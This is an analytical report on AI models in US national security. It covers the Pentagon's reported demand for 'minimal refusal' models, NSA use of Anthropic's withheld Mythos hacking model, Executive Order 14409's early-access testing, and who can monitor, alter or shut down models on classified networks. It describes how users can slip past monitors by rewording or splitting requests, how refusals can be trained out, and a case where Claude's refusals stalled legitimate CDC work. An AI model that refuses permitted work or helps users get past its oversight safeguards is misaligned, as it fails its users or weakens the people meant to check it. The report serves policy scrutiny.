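OpenAI denies that it accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the released document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department. He said OpenAI had rejected the language and the department had agreed to remove it. However, The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, executed contracts, excluding drafts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft.

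The government changed its account of the document within hours. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. After The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the Pentagon's technology chief, said there might have been "stray voltage or wires crossing". He suggested the document might be a draft, but was unsure what it was or why officials had released it. He promised a full explanation and later stopped replying.

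Days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the department would share the correct one, but gave no date. The Intercept did not have the correct version when it published its article, and there is no sign that the department has released it since.

The papers are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses. OpenAI accepts this, and says in its defence that the department proposed the language. The papers are weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed. The signatures of 6 February and the lawyer's first answer both suggest that it did, but the phrase could have been removed before signing, and government offices do sometimes release the wrong file. OpenAI has also issued a flat denial, which would be reckless if false because the release of one document could disprove it. The papers contain no evidence that OpenAI built such a model, or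 of how one would behave.

The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with the company. That could be true even if the earlier February version had contained it, because the parties amended the agreement again on 27 February to cover classified networks. That amendment still has the heading about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. So the Pentagon kept some project on mission models after the phrase was supposedly removed, and outsiders cannot see how the final contract defines them.

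The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI for using its articles to train ChatGPT. This is a reason to read its interpretations with some care, but the documents came from the government.

### What OpenAI means by guardrails

On 28 February, the day after it signed the classified amendment, OpenAI said it was not giving the department "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained models", and was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. Evans told The Intercept in September that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross the company's public red lines.

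These statements do not rule out a model that refuses far fewer requests than ChatGPT. The consumer version declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept. OpenAI could train that refusal out of a military model, keep the refusal to track Americans, and truthfully say that the guardrails were on. The company has not published a refusal rate for any military model, so the word "guardrails" could cover a wide range of behaviour.

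Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably refers to little or no safeguards on the model. That may be true of the model itself, but filters outside it can still block its answers, and OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over those filters. It is unclear how well they would work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company did not yet fully understand which safeguards a secure deployment needs, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*.

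OpenAI also accused other AI labs of having "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" in national security deployments and of relying mainly on usage policies. It did not name the labs or offer evidence, but it claimed in the same text that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, says that Anthropic's Claude Gov still refused some requests, and that classifiers outside the model could block a request or flag it for later analysis. It was not a "helpful only" model, meaning one that follows instructions and isn't trained to refuse harmful ones. His account is sympathetic to Anthropic and not reliable on every point. For example, he calls Claude Gov the only language model successfully deployed on classified networks, which seems to conflict with Microsoft's announcements.

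OpenAI's charge may still be partly correct. Anthropic says that Claude Gov refuses less with classified material, which could be called a reduced guardrail. If Mowshowitz is right, it would be false to say that guardrails were removed. Neither company has released anything that would let a reader compare their safeguards.

### The case for and against fewer refusals

The strongest reason for fewer refusals is that analysts routinely have to read about bombs, poisons, assassinations and break-ins to computer networks, because the people they study plan such things. A public model is cautious with these subjects partly because the user could be anyone. On a classified network, the agency has already vetted every user, so the same caution prevents less harm and interferes with legitimate work more often. If the model refuses to analyze an intercepted sabotage plan, the warning may arrive late.

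Khlaaf dislikes the idea of minimal refusals, but also worries that private corporations make decisions in warfare that are a state's responsibility, including which guardrails constrain a military. A company makes one of those decisions when it trains a model to refuse, and the officer who meets the refusal has nobody to appeal to. The Pentagon takes this view much further. According to LexBlog, its January 2026 policy defines responsible AI as free from "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with a system's responses, and rejects any usage limits beyond those in statute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech that month, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

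The case against letting government versions refuse less is that a refusal can block an unlawful order from the officials using the model. Carrying out such an order has usually taken many people, some of whom might object, resign or tell a lawyer. If a model compiles the list of names, drafts the instructions and writes the justification, fewer people are in a position to object, and the model's refusal may be the last check before the order takes effect. That check would work even when the order is secret and no journalist or judge knows about it.

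But a model is an unreliable last check. It receives only what the user types or the agency connects to it, so an official can hide the purpose of a request or split it into harmless-looking pieces. A determined user can also reword a request until it works. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a defence of OpenAI's contract from inside the company, responds that safeguards against mass surveillance need not be perfect because such surveillance is done on a mass scale.

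Suppose that safeguards catch only 5 percent of forbidden requests, and that each request is independent. The chance that 100 forbidden requests all get through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent, while a single request gets through 95 percent of the time. Weak safeguards could therefore expose a large programme but miss a single terrible order. The 0.6 percent figure depends on independence, which is doubtful because a user who finds a wording that works can use it again. Somebody must also act on what the safeguards catch, and a reply to the essay questioned the reliance on technical safeguards without legal backing.

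### How to measure the difference

Both sides could be right about the same model. It may refuse an analyst's request mostly because of the subject or a classification marking, whereas it might refuse an unlawful order because of the order's purpose. A developer could, at least in principle, reduce the first kind of refusal without changing the second.

To find out whether it had, a tester would need two sets of requests. One would hold lawful tasks that public models tend to refuse, such as mapping the leadership of a foreign militia from intercepted messages. The other would hold unlawful tasks that need the same skills, such as mapping the leadership of a peaceful protest group at home. The tester would put both sets to the public model and the government version and report the refusal rates separately. A single overall rate can hide the difference, as in this example with invented figures,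 where 1 request in 100 is unlawful:

| Model | Refuses lawful requests | Refuses unlawful requests | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | 40% | 95% | 41% |
| Government version A | 2% | 95% | 2.9% |
| Government version B | 2% | 10% | 2.1% |

Version A does what the analyst needs and version B will help with nearly anything, yet their overall refusal rates differ by less than one percentage point. A contract that required only "minimal refusal rates" would favour version B. The main problem with the disputed wording, whoever wrote it, is that it does not distinguish between refusals the Pentagon has good reason to remove and those that protect the public from the Pentagon.

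A real test would be harder than the table suggests because whether a task is lawful often depends on facts outside the request, which the tester would have to write into each scenario. The tester should also run the model with and without its external filters, since a good filter makes a model that answers everything safer than its refusal rate implies, but only while the filter is on.

No independent test of a government version appears to be public, and the agencies may not have done much testing either. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor AI systems that their makers treat as proprietary. It also reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its agency-wide efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk of civilian harm. The Decoder reported that after OpenAI revised its contract, Noam Brown, one of the company's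 researchers, wrote that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or intelligence agencies.

An outsider could do much of this testing without seeing classified information. The requests can be fictional, and the tester could work with a copy of the model on an unclassified machine, set up with the agency's instructions and filters, unless the developer trained the model on classified data. The developer and the agency would have to agree, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such an arrangement for its military models.

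## Do national security agencies get stronger models than the public does?

At least one agency has almost certainly had a stronger model than the public could use. By April 2026 the NSA, which breaks into foreign computer systems and helps protect American ones, was reportedly using an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release. But five months later, an official using the Pentagon's own systems complained that a Claude subscription at home was far more useful than the AI at work.

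### Who received the withheld hacking models

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, it set up Project Glasswing to let chosen organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that around 40 organisations had access, slightly below other counts, and that Anthropic had named only 12. Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then trying to cut Anthropic off as a supply-chain risk.

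Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite a blacklist, but Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). In May, Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) cited several of its own sources, who said the NSA had been testing Mythos. The Financial Times then reported that the NSA was using Mythos in offensive operations, meaning break-ins to other people's systems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The model could reportedly help the agency enter networks in China or Iran. About six Anthropic engineers were said to be working at the agency to adapt the model and support its use, but it wasn't clear whether they took part in live operations.

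The evidence that the NSA has access is fairly strong, since different outlets found their own sources. The claim of offensive use depends on the Financial Times alone. The terms of the NSA's access are almost entirely unknown. The Decoder reports that the NSA's supply was exempt from the Pentagon's ban, but does not say what Anthropic forbade or whether the NSA's copy refuses anything. If engineers were adapting that copy, it may differ from the one Glasswing partners use.

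The NSA also seems to have lost access to Mythos 5 for a while. Russia Herald's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool* reprints an account by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, of a New York Times report that the June export restrictions cut the agency off while it was using the model to look for software weaknesses. RT has an interest in embarrassing the NSA, but the story fits the Congressional Research Service's finding that Anthropic switched the model off for all customers. The story also suggests that the agency was using a service Anthropic ran, without its own copy of the weights.

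The NSA's British counterparts have also said they can use Mythos, through the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Axios. American civilian agencies were negotiating for access in April, when Anthropic was barred from Pentagon contracts but could still sell to the rest of the government (Axios, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). By June, Anthropic had widened access to 150 organisations in 15 countries. The NSA therefore had a model the public lacked, but so did many private companies, which mostly used it to scan their own systems.

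OpenAI made a similar choice in May, when it offered limited previews of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a tool for finding and patching vulnerabilities. Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), a repost of a Politico story, mentions the preview but does not mention any government recipients. OpenAI later limited the advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to selected users. It is unclear which security agencies, if any, received access to either.

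### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a way for the government to see powerful models early. The process has several steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, develop a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack.
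2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" who will have the model early.

Participation is voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

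The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. Partners can get a model well before the public does. Mythos reached partners about two months before the public got a related model, so on that timetable the order could have put the government about three months ahead of the public.

The order does not define the "access" it promises. Officials might send questions to a model on the developer's servers, or they might receive the weights. They might get the model with its filters on or off, and testers need them off to see what an attacker could do with the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says participating companies may also face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results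 of red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It warns that the government may miss risks if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Brennan Center also asks what happens if the 30 days run out while officials and a developer still disagree. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, but would have to consider how the government might retaliate.

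Government testing predates this order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Gold's *'It feels like early COVID'* reported that the White House had CAISI delete the announcement within days because it would conflict with the coming order, and later told the centre to stop communicating with the public. CAISI has about 30 staff. Some officials want the NSA to do the testing, while others say that only CAISI has the right people and that the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way.

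Developers kept sharing models with the government while this argument went on. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. She doesn't say which agencies were involved or how long they had. OpenAI has said it supports federal testing, possibly at CAISI. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed OpenAI's view of NSA-run testing among the questions to watch.

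### Whether testing can turn into operational use

The order does not limit officials to testing the models they receive. It makes their access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and several other matters, including "use", so a developer could insist that the NSA only evaluate its model. Whether any developer has done so depends on the framework and on agreements made under it, which the government has not published.

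Some officials wanted early access to models for more than evaluation. In May, a few weeks before Trump signed the order, one told Politico that part of the goal was for intelligence agencies to "study and exploit" them before Russia and China knew what the models could do. "Exploit" might mean hacking with the models or only learning from them.

The NSA also does its testing close to its operations. Its AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. The centre also advises a group from the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, that is studying how to deploy commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. One general runs both the NSA and Cyber Command. There is no publicly known barrier between testing models and advising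 on their use, though none of this is improper, and people who have tested a model are well placed to do both.

The best reason to doubt that testing access would become operational use is how long security approval takes. The Pentagon needed more than six months to get ChatGPT onto GenAI.mil, so a model on loan for 30 days is unlikely to become part of a classified system. Hacking is an exception, because its results can outlast the access. If testers use a model to find an unknown flaw in widely used software, the NSA still knows about the flaw after the 30 days end and can report it for repair or save it for a later break-in.

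The order leans towards fixing vulnerabilities. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury in consultation with the NSA, to confirm them and distribute patches. However, it doesn't require testers to report the flaws they find to the clearinghouse. Whether they would find any new flaws depends on the benchmark, which is classified. If the benchmark uses only invented software or known flaws, this is much less of a concern.

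An agency may not need to stretch its testing access to cover ordinary work, because the administration also wants it to have the models for that purpose. Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs security agencies to give their staff broad access to the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports early access for the NSA. He told a conference in May that it would be "insane" for the agency to lack the most capable hacking tools, though he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department.

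### The unpublished framework

On 4 August officials went through the finished or nearly finished framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would see the details. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) also reports that it is unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could.

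A few details of the framework have leaked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference. The White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework reportedly does not cover open-weight models.

The day before the meeting, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to senior officials asking for a public framework. They asked how the government would decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. These are good questions, but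 they are mostly about whether the government will treat developers fairly. In Campus Technology's summary of the letter, the senators do not ask what agencies may do with a model while they have it.

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said that if governments were using harmful capabilities that companies were still building or testing, "we wouldn't know" (AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*). Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers also criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, according to the technology site TNW.

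Some of the secrecy is defensible. Campus Technology points out that a published hacking benchmark could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. That justifies keeping the test questions secret, but publishing the rules about who may use a model, and for what, would help attackers very little.

Critics disagree about how much the secrecy hides. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the president has created "de facto licensing" and now decides who gets powerful models early. A Semafor columnist thinks the framework is too immature for that, writing that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". Gold's reporting partly supports the columnist, since people at the AI companies were still confused in late August about which models the government would review. But the NSA had Mythos months before the framework existed, so an agency can get privileged access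 to a model without one.

### Slower tools on government systems

Most of the national security workforce has nothing close to Mythos. In September a US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no API, the interface that lets other software use a model. The official also could not build agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, or use the AI in an email inbox.

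That twelvefold difference is one anonymous person's estimate. It may also be too pessimistic about agents, since a Navy photograph published with the same article shows the GenAI.mil team training sailors in July to build them. Another official told Vincent that staff could not bring in work unless they had run it through AI at least once.

The official complained about the software around the model. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on GenAI.mil come from the same developers as the public versions. A strong model in a plain chat window can be less useful than a slightly weaker one that can read email and run programs. The gap may well be smaller on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that military users of the Maven toolkit liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, though he has an interest in saying so after pushing Anthropic out.

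The White House seems to accept that national security staff have less capable AI than the public does. NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to change how they buy AI, with the aim of "closing the capability gap" between the two groups. The memorandum does not state which group is behind, but ordering agencies to buy faster would make little sense if their staff were ahead.

### How large the advantage is

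An agency can be ahead of the public because its model is more capable, because it gets the model sooner, or because the model has fewer restrictions. The evidence for each differs a good deal from one group to another:

| Who | More capable model | Head start | Fewer restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Mythos, according to anonymous sources | About two months over the public counterpart | Not public |
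| Testers under Executive Order 14409 | Any covered model that a developer submits | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Depends on unpublished terms |
| Agencies using Claude Gov | Anthropic claims better language and intelligence skills | None documented | Yes, for classified material, by Anthropic's account |
| Pentagon staff on GenAI.mil | None documented | None; ChatGPT arrived over six months after the announcement | None documented |

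Capability and restrictions are hard to separate for Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, which are the most important case. If the two models share most of their underlying ability, the privileged users' advantage is mainly that their version refuses fewer requests. A member of the public who bypassed Fable's safeguards would gain some of the same power, and Gold reports that this possibility led to the June export restrictions.

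The government can lengthen its own head start by delaying other people's access as well as by speeding up its own. The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give Mythos to more organisations, according to an article by a computer scientist in Westword, a Denver newspaper. Around the time of the export order, it also asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI objected and later released the model widely. The reported motive in these cases was to keep hacking tools away from criminals and foreign states. A delay would also protect the NSA's lead, though there is no evidence that officials intended this.

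Anthropic predicted in the spring that abilities like Mythos's would be widely available within a year. If so, the NSA's lead with any one model lasts months, and the agency stays ahead only if developers keep giving it new models early.

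## Who can watch, change or stop a model once it runs on a classified network?

After a developer delivers a model to a classified network, how much it can see or control depends mostly on who runs the software around the model. The developer may still be able to block individual requests, or it may not know that anyone has made one. OpenAI says it can check how the Pentagon uses its models, while Anthropic has told two courts that it can neither see nor stop what the Pentagon does with Claude.

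### Three ways to host a model

If the developer runs the safety stack, the analyst's request to summarise a secret foreign cable travels over a secure network to an approved data centre, where the developer's filters score it. Another company may own the building and the machines, but the developer operates the filters and could in principle block the request, tighten a filter later or end the service. OpenAI describes its classified agreement in roughly these terms.

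In another arrangement, the developer trains the model and hands it to a cloud company or to an integrator, a firm such as Palantir that builds other companies' products into a system for the customer. The analyst's request goes to that company's servers, and nothing goes back to the developer. Claude Gov worked this way. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's part in deployment ended once it supplied the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

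An agency that holds the weights on its own machines can keep the logs to itself, remove the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing, all without outside help. Any agency can do this with Meta's Llama. At least one government laboratory also runs a closed frontier model on its own machine. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the models arrived there the same year. But it isn't clear whether Los Alamos could copy or retrain OpenAI's models, or whether the Pentagon could do so with the Claude models that Anthropic supplied.

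| | Developer runs the safety stack | Cloud company or integrator runs the network | Agency holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Developer, probably on a cloud company's servers | Host or agency, with the original at the developer | Agency |
| Who sees requests and logs | Agency; developer's cleared staff, to an unpublished extent | Agency, perhaps the host, but not the developer | Agency |
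| Who installs updates | Developer updates the filters; who approves a new model is not public | Host or agency, after both have tested the new model | Agency, which can also retrain the model |
| Who can switch it off | Developer, host or agency | Host or agency | Agency |
| Who would notice misuse | The user's colleagues; the developer, if the request itself looks wrong | The user's colleagues, perhaps the host's staff | The user's colleagues |
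| Example | OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 | Claude Gov | Llama on an agency's own machines; possibly OpenAI's models at Los Alamos |
| Basis for these entries | OpenAI's description | Mostly sworn statements that the government did not rebut | Mostly inference from what holding weights allows |

The row on switching off covers technical ability. An agency may be able to switch a model off but depend on it too much to do so quickly. When President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The Pentagon, which used Claude in its operations, gave its offices 180 days and was still finishing the removal in September.

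A developer that runs its own service can switch off a model just as abruptly, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. But Anthropic could not have switched off Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### What OpenAI could verify

OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". The company also refuses to put models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone, because it reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thought this restriction made no difference, because its models would run in the cloud anyway.

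Cloud hosting alone does not let the developer see how a model is used. Claude Gov ran on Amazon's infrastructure, and Anthropic could not read any prompts. If OpenAI has an advantage, it comes from running the filters and having staff who can look at the results. But the company has not said whether its classifiers can block a request or only record it, who may read the logs, or whether the department must approve a new filter. The answers may be in the "System Oversight" section of the 27 February amendment, though the government blacked out all of that section before releasing the amendment to The Intercept. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but their classified agreements have not been released.

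Even if the classifiers work well and OpenAI's researchers can read every alert, they may not have the information needed to judge a request. If an officer uploads a table of phone locations and asks which phones were near a certain building twice in one week, neither the table nor the question shows the officer's purpose, the source of the data or the nationality of the phones' owners. US Special Operations Command, for example, bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users (Laperruque, 2026, *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*). If only 1 percent of them were American, the military had location data on nearly a million Americans.

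Suppose OpenAI's researcher then asks the officer what the search is for. He may answer that the purpose is lawful and that she has no need to know more. Her clearance doesn't entitle her to the details, and she may not be free to describe the problem to a manager without a clearance. She could recommend that the company block such requests, but she wouldn't know this search's purpose, which determines whether it was legal.

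Even if she knew all the facts, she might not know how the government interprets the law. The executive branch has never published its reasons for believing that buying such data complies with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and no independent court has ruled on the practice. Laperruque also recalls the secret memos of 2001 in which the Justice Department claimed that dragnet surveillance and torture were legal. Officials treated those memos as the law for years before the government withdrew them.

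Mowshowitz also says that both sides in Anthropic's negotiations believed a company that accepts "all lawful use" may not build filters that deliberately refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. He doesn't vouch for this reading. If it is right, OpenAI could block a use only if it had some confidence that the use was unlawful or broke a specific term, and its staff may be unable to establish either.

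Some limits are much easier to verify, and OpenAI can probably check those whose violations show up in the text of requests. A request to give every resident of a city a loyalty score is suspicious whatever the officer's explanation, and so is an instruction to choose and fire at targets without human approval. OpenAI's claim is weakest where a limit depends on purpose or legal authority, as the surveillance limit often does.

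OpenAI also says that military intelligence agencies such as the NSA may not use its services under this agreement. The company could enforce this by refusing them accounts. Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, or when an intelligence agency asks another military office to run a search on its behalf. In the second case, the logs would identify the office that ran the search but probably not the agency that asked for it.

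### Whether Anthropic could disable Claude

The Pentagon feared that a supplier would have too much control. On 2 March, Emil Michael wrote the memo that justified labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He also feared "drift", meaning the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

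Anthropic answered with sworn declarations, including one from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The company said that a delivered model is static, so it does not drift, and that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the department's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not intervene.

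To change the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement. The department and the cloud companies then test the new model with prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The company made the same case to the appeals court in Washington in April, saying it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

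Anthropic's sworn testimony is the best evidence on any of the classified deployments, although the company had an obvious interest in looking harmless. The government operated the systems and had strong reason to contradict the testimony. Instead, it backed away from its own claim, and Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access.

Her findings conflict with Mowshowitz's account, in which classifiers could block requests and Anthropic engineers could monitor queries. The sworn version deserves more weight. Engineers working at a customer's site may have seen some queries there, even though the company had no access from outside.

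The evidence that helped Anthropic in court also casts some doubt on its safety claims. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its models were "purely contractual" and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. In Anthropic's case, this largely supports OpenAI's charge that other labs relied mainly on usage policies.

After dropping its claim about delivered models, the government argued that Anthropic might hide something in the next one. Lin replied that the department tests each model and decides when to install it. The government offered no evidence that its tests would miss a hidden change, although tests with prompts only sample a model's behaviour. Lin also said that many defence suppliers could try to secretly add unwanted functions to an update, so the risk was hardly unique to Anthropic.

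The appeals court in Washington took the fear more seriously. Its majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing national security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says the judges counted restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model as a way of manipulating it. The two courts applied different statutes, but their findings about the technology are compatible, since Anthropic has a great deal of control over what it trains into a model before delivery and none over the model afterward.

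An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 shows the effect of this earlier control. The agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Nothing in the court record suggests malice, but an agency with a legitimate task had to wait for Anthropic to resolve the refusals, which a military unit might not have time to do.

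The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. That is true, but it applies at least as much to OpenAI. By its own account, OpenAI runs live filters on the Pentagon's classified work and can update them, which is much closer to what Michael feared than anything Anthropic had.

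The department accepted this from OpenAI within days of rejecting Anthropic, possibly because OpenAI's filters only record requests or because the department kept the right to overrule them. It may also have trusted OpenAI more. In either of the first two cases, OpenAI has less control than its announcement implies.

### Engineers alongside military users

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February places engineers with military staff to help them set up and use the system. The engineers can go to combatant commands, components run by the individual services, and components in a theatre of operations. Anthropic reportedly had about six engineers at the NSA. The Intercept quotes Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, as saying that engineers are working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing.

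These engineers could notice things that no filter can. After a month with a targeting team, an engineer will have learned what the team is trying to do and can tell whether its requests match what it says it is doing. But the engineers' job is to make the system useful to that team. They also depend on the government for their clearances and access, and secrecy rules limit what they can tell their employer. It is not publicly known whether they have a duty, or even a right, to report a breach of the company's limits.

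Without such people, a developer may find out late, or never, how its model was used. The Intercept reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the company's tools played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. His answer is consistent with the sworn evidence that Anthropic had no logs to check.

The company can also ask its partners how its model is being used, but the government may hold the question against it. Scientific American cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation. The court record doesn't name the operation or the supplier, though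 they may well be the Maduro raid and Palantir. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, and the company did nothing to stop the use. Michael still counted the question among his reasons for calling Anthropic a risk.

His memo also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role" in operations. He explained in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. That could have caused a delay in an emergency. But Anthropic would not have known the department needed an exception unless the department called, so the veto would have depended on the department's honesty.

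### Who may change the model

The Pentagon wants the legal right to alter AI systems without their makers. According to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a guide that the department published in August 2025 advises Pentagon contracting officers to obtain licences to modify and upgrade AI systems, with or without the original contractor. The department learned from experience why such rights matter. In 2006, government auditors found that the Army and Air Force had trouble planning the upkeep of aircraft such as the C-17 and the F-22 because they had not acquired rights to the technical data.

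The guide shows what the department seeks, which may be more than the AI developers have granted. The excerpts OpenAI published contain no term on who owns a model or who may retrain it. The Intercept's account of the contracts mentions no term on who owns a model trained on data the department shares. Ownership matters because Anthropic's 2025 agreement included prototypes adjusted on the department's data. If the data were secret, the adjusted weights would probably be secret too, and the developer could not simply copy them to its own systems.

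An agency that has a model's weights can modify the model even without the right to do so, but the right is of little use without the weights. If the agency has both, it could legally train the model to stop refusing requests that the developer had deliberately trained it to refuse, unless the contract forbade this. If it has only the weights, the same training would break the contract, but the developer would be unlikely to find out if the model ran on an isolated network.

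### How far a developer can enforce its own limits

A developer that runs the safety stack has the most power. It can refuse one kind of request and leave the rest of the service running, which is far less drastic than ending the contract. But it has to understand what it sees, and much of the relevant information may be withheld from it. OpenAI says it can terminate its agreement if the department breaks the terms.

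A company may find it hard to terminate its contract. Trope explains that under the ordinary procurement rules, a contractor must keep working while it disputes a contract with the government. Google probably faced this problem on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel, but Google finished the work and did not seek another contract. Prototype agreements are exempt from most of the ordinary rules, so OpenAI may have more freedom to terminate, but the contract excerpts it has published don't show whether it does.

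A developer loses most of its control over a model once it delivers it to a network that someone else runs. Its training still shapes the model's behavior, and it can refuse to supply the next version. Because models become outdated within months, withholding upgrades puts pressure on the customer, but it works slowly and only if the customer has no good alternative. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in about six months. The developer can also complain of a breach of contract if it learns of one, perhaps from an integrator or a newspaper.

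Once an agency holds the weights, it can change or remove even the limits trained into the model. The developer can still sue or refuse to supply a successor, but the agency would have all the evidence needed for a lawsuit.

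## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon decide about who sets the limits?

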